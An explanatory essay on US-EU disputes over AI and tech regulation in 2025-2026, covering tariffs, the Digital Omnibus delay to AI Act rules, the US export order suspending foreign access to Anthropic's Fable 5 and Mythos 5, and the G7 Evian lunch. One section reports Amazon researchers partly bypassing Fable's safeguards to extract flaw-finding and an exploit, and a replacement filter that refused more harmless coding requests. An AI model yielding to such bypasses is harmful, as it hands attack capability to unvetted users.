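On 5 September 2025 the Commission fined Google about $3.5 billion for favouring its own advertising technology, and Trump threatened a Section 301 investigation the same day (The Washington Times, 2025). In December the Commission fined Musk's social network, X, under the Digital Services Act. USTR responded by threatening "fees or restrictions on foreign services". The European companies it named included SAP, Siemens, Spotify and Mistral, according to TechInformed's *U.S. threatens fees or restrictions on European service providers*. Mistral, Europe's best-known AI developer, thus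 risked losing American business over rules on social media and competition. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* cited an unnamed source who said a Section 301 case was in preparation.

A week later the US State Department barred five Europeans from the country. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the drafting of the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. The others were Imran Ahmed and Clare Melford, who run groups that track online hate and disinformation, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of the German organisation HateAid. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of "extraterritorial censorship", a complaint about online speech rather than AI safety. Breton had left the Commission more than a year earlier, so barring him could not change any pending decision, but it showed serving officials what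 might happen to them.

Early in 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down Trump's broadest tariffs, which he had imposed under emergency powers. He replaced them with a temporary 10 percent import tax and needed something more durable. In March USTR opened two Section 301 cases against a long list of economies, one over excess manufacturing capacity and one over goods made with forced labour. In May USTR's *Section 301 Investigations* still listed no case on the EU's digital rules, although USTR had opened a case against Brazil in July 2025 that covered digital trade and the treatment of American social media companies (USTR 2025).

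Greer said in April that Washington was discussing the Digital Markets Act with the Commission "really for the first time ever", as quoted in ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). In June Trump threatened EU countries planning new digital taxes with a 100 percent tariff, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. The EU still kept carrying out its side of the trade deal, and on 25 June it adopted the two regulations needed for its tariff cuts, according to EUbusiness' *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal* (2026).

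The weak truce broke down in July. *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (Foo, 2026) reported on 21 July that 25 members of Congress wanted trade investigations. Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. According to *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026), Trump then announced a Section 301 investigation, saying that the US was not a "PIGGYBANK" for Europe and that the fines would be "entirely reversed".

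A social media post doesn't open a case, however. TrendForce's *Google Fined €890 Million by the EU* (2026) noted that on 27 July there was still only the political announcement. A new investigation would take months, according to Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine*.

The tariff that USTR proposed in November also rests on Section 301, but it concerns manufacturing practices rather than technology rules. Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods and up to 20% on China* (2026) reported a rate of 15 percent for the EU, with comments due by 5 January 2027. The proposal covers 14 economies, including the EU, according to Euronews' *US proposes new tariffs on 14 major trading partners, the EU included* (2026).

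Tariffs can still serve as leverage over technology rules. In November 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the Europeans that they would have to change their digital regulation to get relief from steel and aluminium tariffs. A year later those tariffs were still as high as 50 percent, according to Euronews' *EU-US trade deal under pressure as steel tariffs hit 50%* (2026).

### The American case and the European reply

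Very little of this dispute has been about the AI Act. The lawmakers' letter of July 2026 concerned the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, made a detailed case for retaliating against the Digital Markets Act. A congressional hearing on foreign regulators in December 2025 was titled "Anti-American Antitrust" (Auer, 2025, *Written Testimony of Dirk Auer*). The disputes are easy to confuse because they involve some of the same companies. Google, for example, can be fined for how it ranks hotels in search results and, separately, have to produce a safety report on its Gemini models.

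The American argument is a serious one, though, and it applies fairly easily to AI. Every new frontier model needs testing, documentation and a report to a regulator who may ask for more. A company worth a trillion dollars can afford this, but a challenger with fifty engineers may not, so rules meant to restrain the leading companies can protect them from competition. When a developer launches late in Europe to finish its paperwork, European customers are certain to go without the model for a while, in return for protection against dangers that nobody can yet measure well.

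Americans also object that European rules fall mainly on them. ITIF's *Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301* (2026) calls the Digital Markets Act discriminatory. By mid-2024 the Commission had placed seven companies under that law's strictest duties. Five were American, and a sixth, Booking, is based in Amsterdam but belongs to an American group. The AI Act's computing threshold has a similar effect, because American companies train a large share of the models above it. According to Feng, Greer has calculated that the EU's fines on Google alone exceed 2 percent of the EU budget, more than many member states contribute.

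The AI Act also reaches companies based outside the EU, under Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*. Developers dislike maintaining a separate European version of a model, so an EU requirement can change what people in Ohio use, even though they have no vote in the EU. The copyright duty reaches furthest, since under the Act's recitals a provider should respect European authors' reservations of rights even if it trained the model in a country where the training was lawful.

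The Commission responds that its rules "apply equally and fairly to all companies". Their thresholds are based on size. One of the seven platform companies is Chinese, and a European laboratory that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations has the same duties as OpenAI. Greer's predecessor, Katherine Tai, accepted that a measure with a discriminatory effect may have no discriminatory intent. IELP Blog's *Jamieson Greer on Not Getting Fooled by Discriminatory EU Tech Regulations* (2026) contrasts her view with Greer's and raises the question of what standard he is applying. The standard matters because, if a law discriminates whenever most of the companies it binds are American, no other country can regulate an American-led industry without discriminating.

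Such conditions on foreign products are not unusual. A German car sold in Ohio, for example, has to meet American safety standards. The US also makes decisions that bind foreigners without consulting them, such as the June 2026 export order that cut them off from Anthropic's models. The Commission gave reasons for fining Google, although Trump said there were none. It found that Google placed its own shopping, hotel and transport services above competitors' and stopped app developers from steering users to cheaper offers elsewhere.

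On costs the Europeans have a weaker reply, because the Commission has largely accepted the criticism and begun rewriting its own rules.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act. According to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the member states gave final approval on 29 June 2026, and the text was published on 24 July, nine days before the deadline it was meant to move. It took effect on 27 July. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) lists its aims as reducing the regulatory burden and addressing implementation problems.

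The main change concerns high-risk systems, which are AI products for uses where a mistake can badly hurt someone, such as screening job applicants or helping to control a medical device. Their makers must manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models, including frontier models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
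| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems sold on their own | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus also adds prohibitions, including one on apps that make fake nude pictures of real people. It also makes it easier to use sensitive personal data to look for bias, according to the same update. Companies whose systems were generating images or text before August 2026 get extra time to mark the output as artificial, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

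The amendments left the computing threshold, duties and fines for frontier models unchanged, but strengthened the EU's position in one respect. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for supervising a product when the same company or group makes both the product and the general-purpose model it is built on, though national authorities remain responsible in some cases. OpenAI therefore deals mainly with one regulator over ChatGPT instead of up to 27, which is simpler for OpenAI and gives the AI Office a fuller view of the company.

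Suppose a firm in Munich uses Heron, the imaginary Californian model, to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The Omnibus gives the firm sixteen more months to meet the high-risk rules, which would otherwise have applied to it from August 2026, but gives Heron's developer no extra time for its safety report on the model.

### Why Europe delayed

The Commission attributes the delay to late technical standards. Companies usually show that they comply with EU product law by following detailed standards written by European standards bodies. Those bodies missed their 2025 deadline for the AI Act, so the Munich firm would have had legal duties without an agreed way to meet them. The Commission first proposed tying the new dates to the arrival of the standards, with a final cut-off, but Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026)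 reviews this and other differences between the proposal and the final law.

This explanation best accounts for which rules the EU delayed. It postponed the high-risk duties, which had no standards, and left in place the frontier duties, for which the Code of Practice filled the gap. But late standards didn't oblige the EU to change the law. It could have kept the original date and held off enforcement for a year, as it had already done for general-purpose models.

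In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that there would be no stopping the clock, no grace period and no pause. Within five months the Commission had proposed a delay for the high-risk rules. The companies got roughly half of what they wanted, and Mistral, which develops general-purpose models, got little relief for them.

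The Commission was also rethinking regulation more broadly. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had delivered a report that partly blamed heavy regulation for Europe's weak competitiveness. Simplifying EU law became one of von der Leyen's priorities. On 11 February 2025 the Commission adopted a work programme that dropped its proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. Vance gave his Paris speech the same day, so the speech can't have been the cause. In September 2025 Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules.

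The best direct evidence for American influence came in November 2025, when the Financial Times quoted a senior EU official as saying that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the AI Act. The timing is also consistent with American influence, since the proposal came three months after the joint statement. But the outcome matches American complaints much less closely. The administration had complained loudest about platform rules and fines, and had written specifically against the Code of Practice. It got a delay to high-risk rules, which helps Siemens and SAP as much as Microsoft. The frontier duties took effect on schedule, and the Commission went on fining Google.

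American pressure may have had more effect on enforcement. The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover. For Google's parent company, that would be more than €30 billion, judging by Lawfare's figure for the AI Act maximum. The fine of July 2026 was less than 3 percent of that amount, which may reflect caution towards Washington or simply an ordinary judgement of how serious the offence was. Outsiders also can't count the investigations that the Commission chose not to open. On the available evidence, Europe would probably have postponed the high-risk rules without American threats, but the threats made it easier for those who already wanted a delay to win the argument.

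### The British bill

The evidence that ministers considered Washington's position is clearer in Britain. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the new government repeated the intention in its first legislative programme that July. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. They later talked of a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which delayed the legislation further.

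By December 2025 the British government had published no draft. Its restraint did not prevent trade disputes with the US, which that month suspended a technology partnership the two countries had signed in September. The US cited grievances including Britain's tax on digital services.

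## The American order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order caught European governments unprepared. They had spent more than a year arguing with Washington over the conditions on which American companies may sell in Europe, and Washington had now stopped one of those companies from selling its best product there.

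### Europe's wait for Mythos

Anthropic had unveiled the first version of Mythos in April. The model was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them, so Anthropic kept it from the public. It gave access only to chosen organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Most of the early partners were American. Cyprus Mail (2026) reported that they included several US banks and about 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software.

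Banks in the euro area had no access, and their supervisors feared that an attacker might get such a model before the banks did. In late April the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, publicly called on the EU to demand access, according to The Next Web. Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank told banks to prepare anyway, because "lack of access is no excuse for inertia", as Startmag quoted him. In Britain, by contrast, Anthropic let the AI Security Institute test the model, and in mid-April it planned to give British financial firms access within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). OpenAI offered European banks GPT-5.5 for similar defensive work, Payment Expert (2026) reported.

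The Commission had little to bargain with. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed", according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. This overstated the Office's authority, because its power to evaluate a model doesn't oblige a company to let the EU use that model to find vulnerabilities in European power grids.

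Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco on 29 May, and the company then offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model. The two sides were also negotiating how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems while European bodies used it, heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported. They had not agreed on the terms when the American order arrived two weeks later.

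### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Anyone who found a general way around Fable's safeguards would therefore have the hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, found a partial way around them. Their prompts got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The US government learned of the findings, and on Friday 12 June senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, held a series of tense calls with Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

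The two sides disagree about those calls. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in the first call and only asked the company to pull Fable within 90 minutes (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Administration officials said that Anthropic had brushed their concerns aside. One told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours" (cited in Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

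The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. It covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the US or working for Anthropic. The company complied, but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had seen evidence only of a narrow bypass, which exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a weakness that small, no frontier company could launch anything. It did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this power to rest on a "statutory process" with clear rules and technical evidence, a kind of process the US doesn't have.

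### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company, usually in confidence, that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a clause in the export regulations that allows Commerce to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

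Neither ground fits the order easily. If an engineer in Lyon asks Fable to correct some code, the request goes to Anthropic's servers and an answer comes back, but the model's weights never leave those servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, advised companies that using software remotely in this way is not an export. Congress is considering a bill to bring remote access under export control, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that BIS currently lacks that power. The military intelligence clause also applies only to particular countries, yet the order shut out Danes and Canadians as well as Russians.

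To cover foreigners inside the US, Commerce relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether a user who sees only the model's answers has received the technology. According to the essay, the government would probably reply that a rival can train a copy of a model on its answers to an enormous number of questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the possibility of copying may not be enough to make access an export, because the regulations exclude compiled software from the rule even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct its original code.

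An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Export licence applications normally go to the State, Defense and Energy departments as well. Using a letter let Commerce act within hours, without first having to convince anyone outside the administration.

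### The security case

The best argument for Commerce's order is the need to act quickly. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A bypass can spread across the internet in an afternoon, and an attack on a bank or hospital may do permanent damage, whereas a model's suspension can be reversed. Officials who have just seen a demonstration from a large cloud company can't easily wait three weeks to learn whether it was serious. Even Mayer Brown, which finds the order's legal reasoning novel, accepts that the public record gave a factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence would use these models. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said it rested on the government's own evaluation.

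Later evidence favours Anthropic. The company reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model it tried could also reproduce the one exploit, including Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap Claude model. Anthropic has an interest in these results, but it says that researchers at CAISI, which belongs to the same department that issued the order, examined Fable's original safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The administration officials who spoke to Fox Business described a much worse bypass that opened up the model's full hacking abilities, but they published nothing that would let an outsider check this.

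A short suspension was defensible given what officials knew that Friday. Selecting users by nationality is harder to defend, since the order as written left an American criminal free to use Fable and shut out a Dutch engineer protecting a hospital. Commerce probably selected by nationality because export law, its only quick legal tool, deals with foreigners. Cybersecurity executives and researchers argued in an open letter that no real risk justified taking the best models away from defenders. Bracy counted nearly 80 signatories, and DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) later reported more than 170.

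### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick partly reversed the order. Anthropic could again supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Fable remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June Commerce dropped the licence requirement for both models, and on 1 July Fable was available again worldwide.

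Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new safety filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless programming requests. It also promised the US government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and staff and computing power to help test them. Within 18 days and without a statute, the government had thus obtained a promise that it could test models before release, which the AI Act does not clearly allow the AI Office to do. The promise is voluntary, but Anthropic had just seen what might happen if it broke its word. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary testing process in Trump's executive order of 2 June.

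Mythos returned to Europe much later than Fable. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on which foreign partners could have it. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), more than three months after the first offer. The agency is allowed to use the model only for defence. By that date Anthropic had a newer version, 5.1, which neither ENISA nor, reportedly, the British institute had received, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The export order accounts for less than three weeks of the wait. Negotiations over the scope of access, and perhaps a wait for approval from Washington, took up the rest.

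The Commission and ENISA are drawing up a plan for regular access to advanced models, with a secure European testing platform due by the end of 2026. If the platform works, the EU will at least not have to restart the argument about secure access for each new model.

### European and Canadian reactions

The Commission accepted that powerful models might need restrictions but objected to being treated like an adversary. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes Regnier as saying, "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe." The order came as Brussels was preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of AI chips and critical minerals. Europeans who had argued for working closely with Washington now had to explain why membership of such alliances had not exempted them. Britain asked for an exemption and the Americans refused, according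 to DW.

At the G7 summit in Evian the following week, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but criticised the order as a "strictly nationalist" reaction (Newsday, 2026). He asked for cooperation between the countries' security agencies, promised more money for French AI in case that cooperation failed, and warned that nobody would buy American models if access to them could end overnight. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said that the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify" and that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI", according to *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026).

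*‘Making China the elephant in the room’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Andrea Renda, research director at the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, as saying that the US was "inaugurating an era" in which it would use AI as a weapon against its allies. He was probably reading too much into one order. Americans lost access to the models too, nobody has produced evidence that Washington wanted a concession from Europe, and the Commerce Department relented within three weeks. Zach Meyers of CERRE, another Brussels think tank, argued more modestly and more plausibly that the order showed a country cut off from advanced models could be "in an extremely vulnerable position", whatever the reason for the cutoff. He also said Europeans wanted "to do something about it, whatever that is".

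### The technology sovereignty package

The Commission had presented its European Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the order. The package contains two proposed laws, the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act, along with a strategy for open-source software and a plan for using AI in the energy system. Von der Leyen said in the European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) that "we cannot afford to depend on others" for the technologies behind hospitals and energy grids.

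The chips law would support European design and manufacturing, and limit the time that authorities may take over permits to 12 months, according to Jones Day's *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets* (2026). The cloud and AI law aims to triple Europe's data centre capacity, as SGH Warsaw School of Economics (2026) notes. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists the sums:

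| Purpose | Target |
|---|---|
| Semiconductors | An additional €120 billion |
| Data centres | €200 billion by 2036 |
| Cloud, AI and "gigafactories" (very large AI computing sites) | €100 billion |
| Open-source software | €2 billion over seven years |

Most of these figures are hoped-for investment. The Commission plans to put in some public money and attract private capital for much of the rest. The main public source would be a proposed European Competitiveness Fund in the EU's 2028 to 2034 budget, so most of the new EU money could not arrive before 2028. Parliament and the member states must also approve both laws, and Bertuzzi found national governments far from agreeing on how much they would spend.

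Europe is also far behind in AI infrastructure. Clemens Fuest, president of the German economic institute ifo, estimated that Europe controls less than 5 percent of the world's total, compared with 75 percent for the US and 15 percent for China, according to DW. New European data centres would still depend on Washington if they used American chips, which the EU said in the 2025 trade deal that it intended to buy.

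European researchers disagree about whether Europe should try to build rival models. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", a joint effort like the one that created a European rival to Boeing. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen doubted that the foundations existed, saying that Mistral had fallen far behind in two years and that Germany's power generation was back at its 1985 level. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not build a rival to Mythos, and proposed securing access through contracts tied to data centre investment and backed by credible trade threats.

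Röttger's route is cheaper and could start sooner. But Anthropic already had contracts with its European customers in June and still cut them off, because a company has to obey its own government. A contract would help only if it also bound the US government, or if Washington would lose something it cared about by breaking it.

### Market power against supply power

The EU's leverage over American developers depends on their wanting to sell to Europeans. In June, however, the US government removed a model from the European market first, for its own reasons.

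A similar order could also interrupt a European audit. Suppose the AI Office starts to evaluate an imaginary model, Heron, a month after its launch, using German, Italian and Belgian experts who examine it over the internet. A week later, Commerce sends Heron's developer a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. The developer would break American law by letting the experts continue, but could face an EU fine for refusing access if it shut them out. A European court might hesitate, though, to punish a company for obeying its own government. The Office couldn't usefully threaten to take Heron off the European market, because the model would already be unavailable there.

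The threat of a cutoff weakens European demands less than it first appears to, because cutting off supply also hurts the US. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 aims to make sure that allies build on American technology, and each shutdown gives those allies a reason to look elsewhere and costs an American company revenue. The threat is therefore more credible in an emergency than as a reply to a request for documents. But in August 2025 Trump threatened to restrict chip exports to countries with digital rules he disliked, so there is a precedent for threatening to withhold technology to punish regulation.

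Another order may also disrupt Americans less. In June they lost access to the models only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals in case there is another order. Once developers can do this reliably, Washington could cut off Europeans without interrupting service to Americans, and would face less pressure at home to lift the order.

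The episode strengthens the case for European testing. The Commission could not judge for itself whether Amazon's discovery was dangerous. It had to choose between the word of an American company and an American department, and a few weeks later it had to trust both that the problem was solved. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told DW that safety "cannot depend on a single firm's goodwill on a given week". It cannot depend on a single government's judgement either, because Washington's next mistake might be to clear a model that puts European hospitals at risk.

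Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, so British officials had their own evidence about the risk. The Americans still refused Britain an exemption. Independent testing can inform a government about a model, but it doesn't secure access to it. Testing is still far cheaper than building rival models. Even a fully staffed AI Office would cost very little compared with the sovereignty package, which needs hundreds of billions of euros and may still not produce a European equivalent of Mythos.

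The timing of access matters as much as money. The order came three days after Fable went on sale. The British institute had already finished its tests by then, but a regulator that waits for a launch before asking for access would barely have begun its request.

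## The G7 lunch with AI executives at Evian

On 17 June 2026, five days after the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models, the G7 leaders had lunch with the heads of about a dozen AI companies. The lunch was the last session of their summit in Evian, France, and lasted more than two hours. Its official topic was "ensuring a safe, fast and efficient deployment of artificial intelligence", according to the G7 Research Group (2026), a University of Toronto team that follows the summits. European leaders had a rare chance to discuss checks on frontier companies with Trump and the companies together, but they mostly asked for access to the models.

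Trump brought Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had issued the order. He sat between Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic sat opposite, next to Macron. Meta sent its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, and Marc Benioff of the business software company Salesforce also attended. The other G7 countries each had a company represented: Mistral from France, Cohere from Canada, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan and Synthesia from Britain. India's Sarvam AI was also on the guest list, and the leaders of Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined the discussion. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, took this range of companies as a sign that the other members see dependence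 on the US as a liability.

Journalists could not attend the lunch. The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026) noted that OpenAI released excerpts of Altman's remarks, and Axios' *New global order* (2026) confirmed quotations from Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. Most other accounts come from participants, many of them anonymous. Unlike several of the other companies, OpenAI briefed reporters afterwards, which may be why Altman's proposal is so prominent in the coverage.

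According to Sky News's *AI's most powerful bosses deliver message to world leaders* (2026), nobody directly mentioned the order against Anthropic. Arthur Mensch of Mistral confirmed this in Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China*. He recalled that the leaders had instead talked about how much their supply chains depend on one another.

### What the executives asked for

Altman, the first executive to speak, wanted an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", provide impartial analysis of what models can do, and give governments a place to cooperate. He said governments had little time, because he expected systems of "astonishing power" within a year or two. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," he told them, and he warned that AI's real risks could become an excuse for concentrating power in a few hands. He wanted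 everyone on Earth to have the technology once safeguards were in place.

He also described OpenAI as an American company that "will be governed by the laws of the United States", though he said he appreciated the sovereignty of the other democracies present. But the AI Act already governed the models OpenAI sold in Europe, and six weeks later the Commission would be able to fine the company for breaking it.

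Hassabis asked for a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies and have the support of the leading laboratories. It could revise its standards every quarter as new dangers appeared. He thought governments had three to five years, a longer estimate than Altman's or Amodei's, and considered the matter too important to leave to technologists.

Accounts differ on what Amodei meant when he told the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". Axios took him to mean that democracies should stand together against authoritarian governments. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) read it as a plea for countries not to adopt different AI rules, which would be a commercial request. In the Financial Times' account, relayed in National Technology News' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei tells G7 to ‘resist temptation to splinter’ over AI*,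 Amodei sympathised with countries trying to keep AI out of the wrong hands but thought democracies should come together, which suggests a polite objection to the order.

The rest of his reported proposal fits the first reading best. He wanted a coalition of democracies under American leadership that would control access to frontier models and "isolate common adversaries" such as China. Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026) adds that he favoured cooperation on cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence, and shutting China out of the trade in chips and components. He expected AI to be better than humans at everything within one or two years, and thought it could become the main source of economic and military power. If he is right, control over access to the models matters at least as much as control over testing.

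The disagreement between Amodei and Altman was narrower than Sky News suggested when it described Amodei as favoring containment and Altman as favoring liberty. Altman supported Amodei's remark about splintering. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that at the start of July he proposed in the Financial Times a forum led by the US that would make the technology available to countries and companies "that participate and follow the rules". A government that stayed out would presumably get less, so the proposal would not give "everyone on Earth" the same access.

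Mensch was the most sceptical. He told Politico that "owning the standards and enforcing them" was the way to become "unassailable" outside the United States, and that American companies tend to ask others to trust standards they set at home and export. He has an interest in this argument, since Mistral sells itself as the European alternative, but standards do favour the companies that help write them. A standards body has to choose which abilities to measure, what score counts as dangerous and what evidence a developer must submit. If engineers from the three largest laboratories advise on those choices, their own models and paperwork will meet the requirements from the first day. Mistral would have to adapt, and a German hospital might refuse to buy any model without the American certificate.

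Aidan Gomez of Cohere was less worried about who would lead. "I think the consensus was we need something," he told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday. The next day he described the consensus a little more precisely, as agreement on finding a way to align standards between democracies (Hemmadi, 2026). He had also said at the lunch that the G7 should make both the most capable AI in the world and the second most capable, a place that China would otherwise take. Victor Riparbelli of Synthesia thought standards were the most realistic area for agreement. He was probably right, because people can support "standards" without deciding whether a company may ignore them.

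### What the governments wanted

Macron wanted democracies, but not authoritarian governments, to have access to frontier models. *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026) reports that he had pleaded with the Americans not to keep the best AI to themselves and expected progress on access within weeks.

Von der Leyen argued from mutual interest. "We use each other's trusted technology, and our financial systems are interconnected," she said, according to The National. This is a good point, because if attackers get into a bank in Milan that could not use the best defensive tools, its American counterparties may lose money too. She also said that the EU and the US make up 70 percent of the global market, To Manifesto reported. In her published remarks, she did not ask for audits or a say over releases. The Commission already had legal powers on the way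 and urgently needed the models, so these priorities were sensible, but they meant that the strongest European checks hardly featured in the conversation.

The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for close coordination with Washington and admitted that Europe had to catch up. Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, agreed that standards were urgent but did not choose between the proposals. He said governments would lose public consent if they could not protect children and free speech while also advancing AI.

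Carney came closest to the American position. He agreed that the US could lead a coalition, according to CNBC's sources, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. He also compared Altman's forum to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system and which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The source for this comparison in Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) is an OpenAI official, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to publicise a prime minister's approval. Canada was also looking for suppliers other than the US, so Carney may simply have been keeping both options open.

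Trump called the meeting "excellent". He told reporters that AI was "both great and could be bad" and that the US was ahead of China, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*. At the lunch, he talked about an uncle who was an engineer at MIT and about the ceasefire with Iran. His reported comments include no commitment to share models or accept a common standard.

### What the leaders put in writing

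The leaders adopted nine statements at Evian, on subjects including cancer, Ebola, drug trafficking and critical minerals, but none with AI in its title. The passage on frontier models is one paragraph in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), between a paragraph on the international financial institutions and a chapter on trade imbalances.

In the paragraph, the leaders ask their finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI with financial supervisors, banks and technology companies. They ask the G7's cyber expert group, which works on the security of the financial sector, to share more information and identify good practice "as appropriate". They also encourage cybersecurity agencies to talk to each other more. The paragraph places no duty on companies and creates no test, audit or licence.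 The phrase "as appropriate" lets the cyber group decide how much to share.

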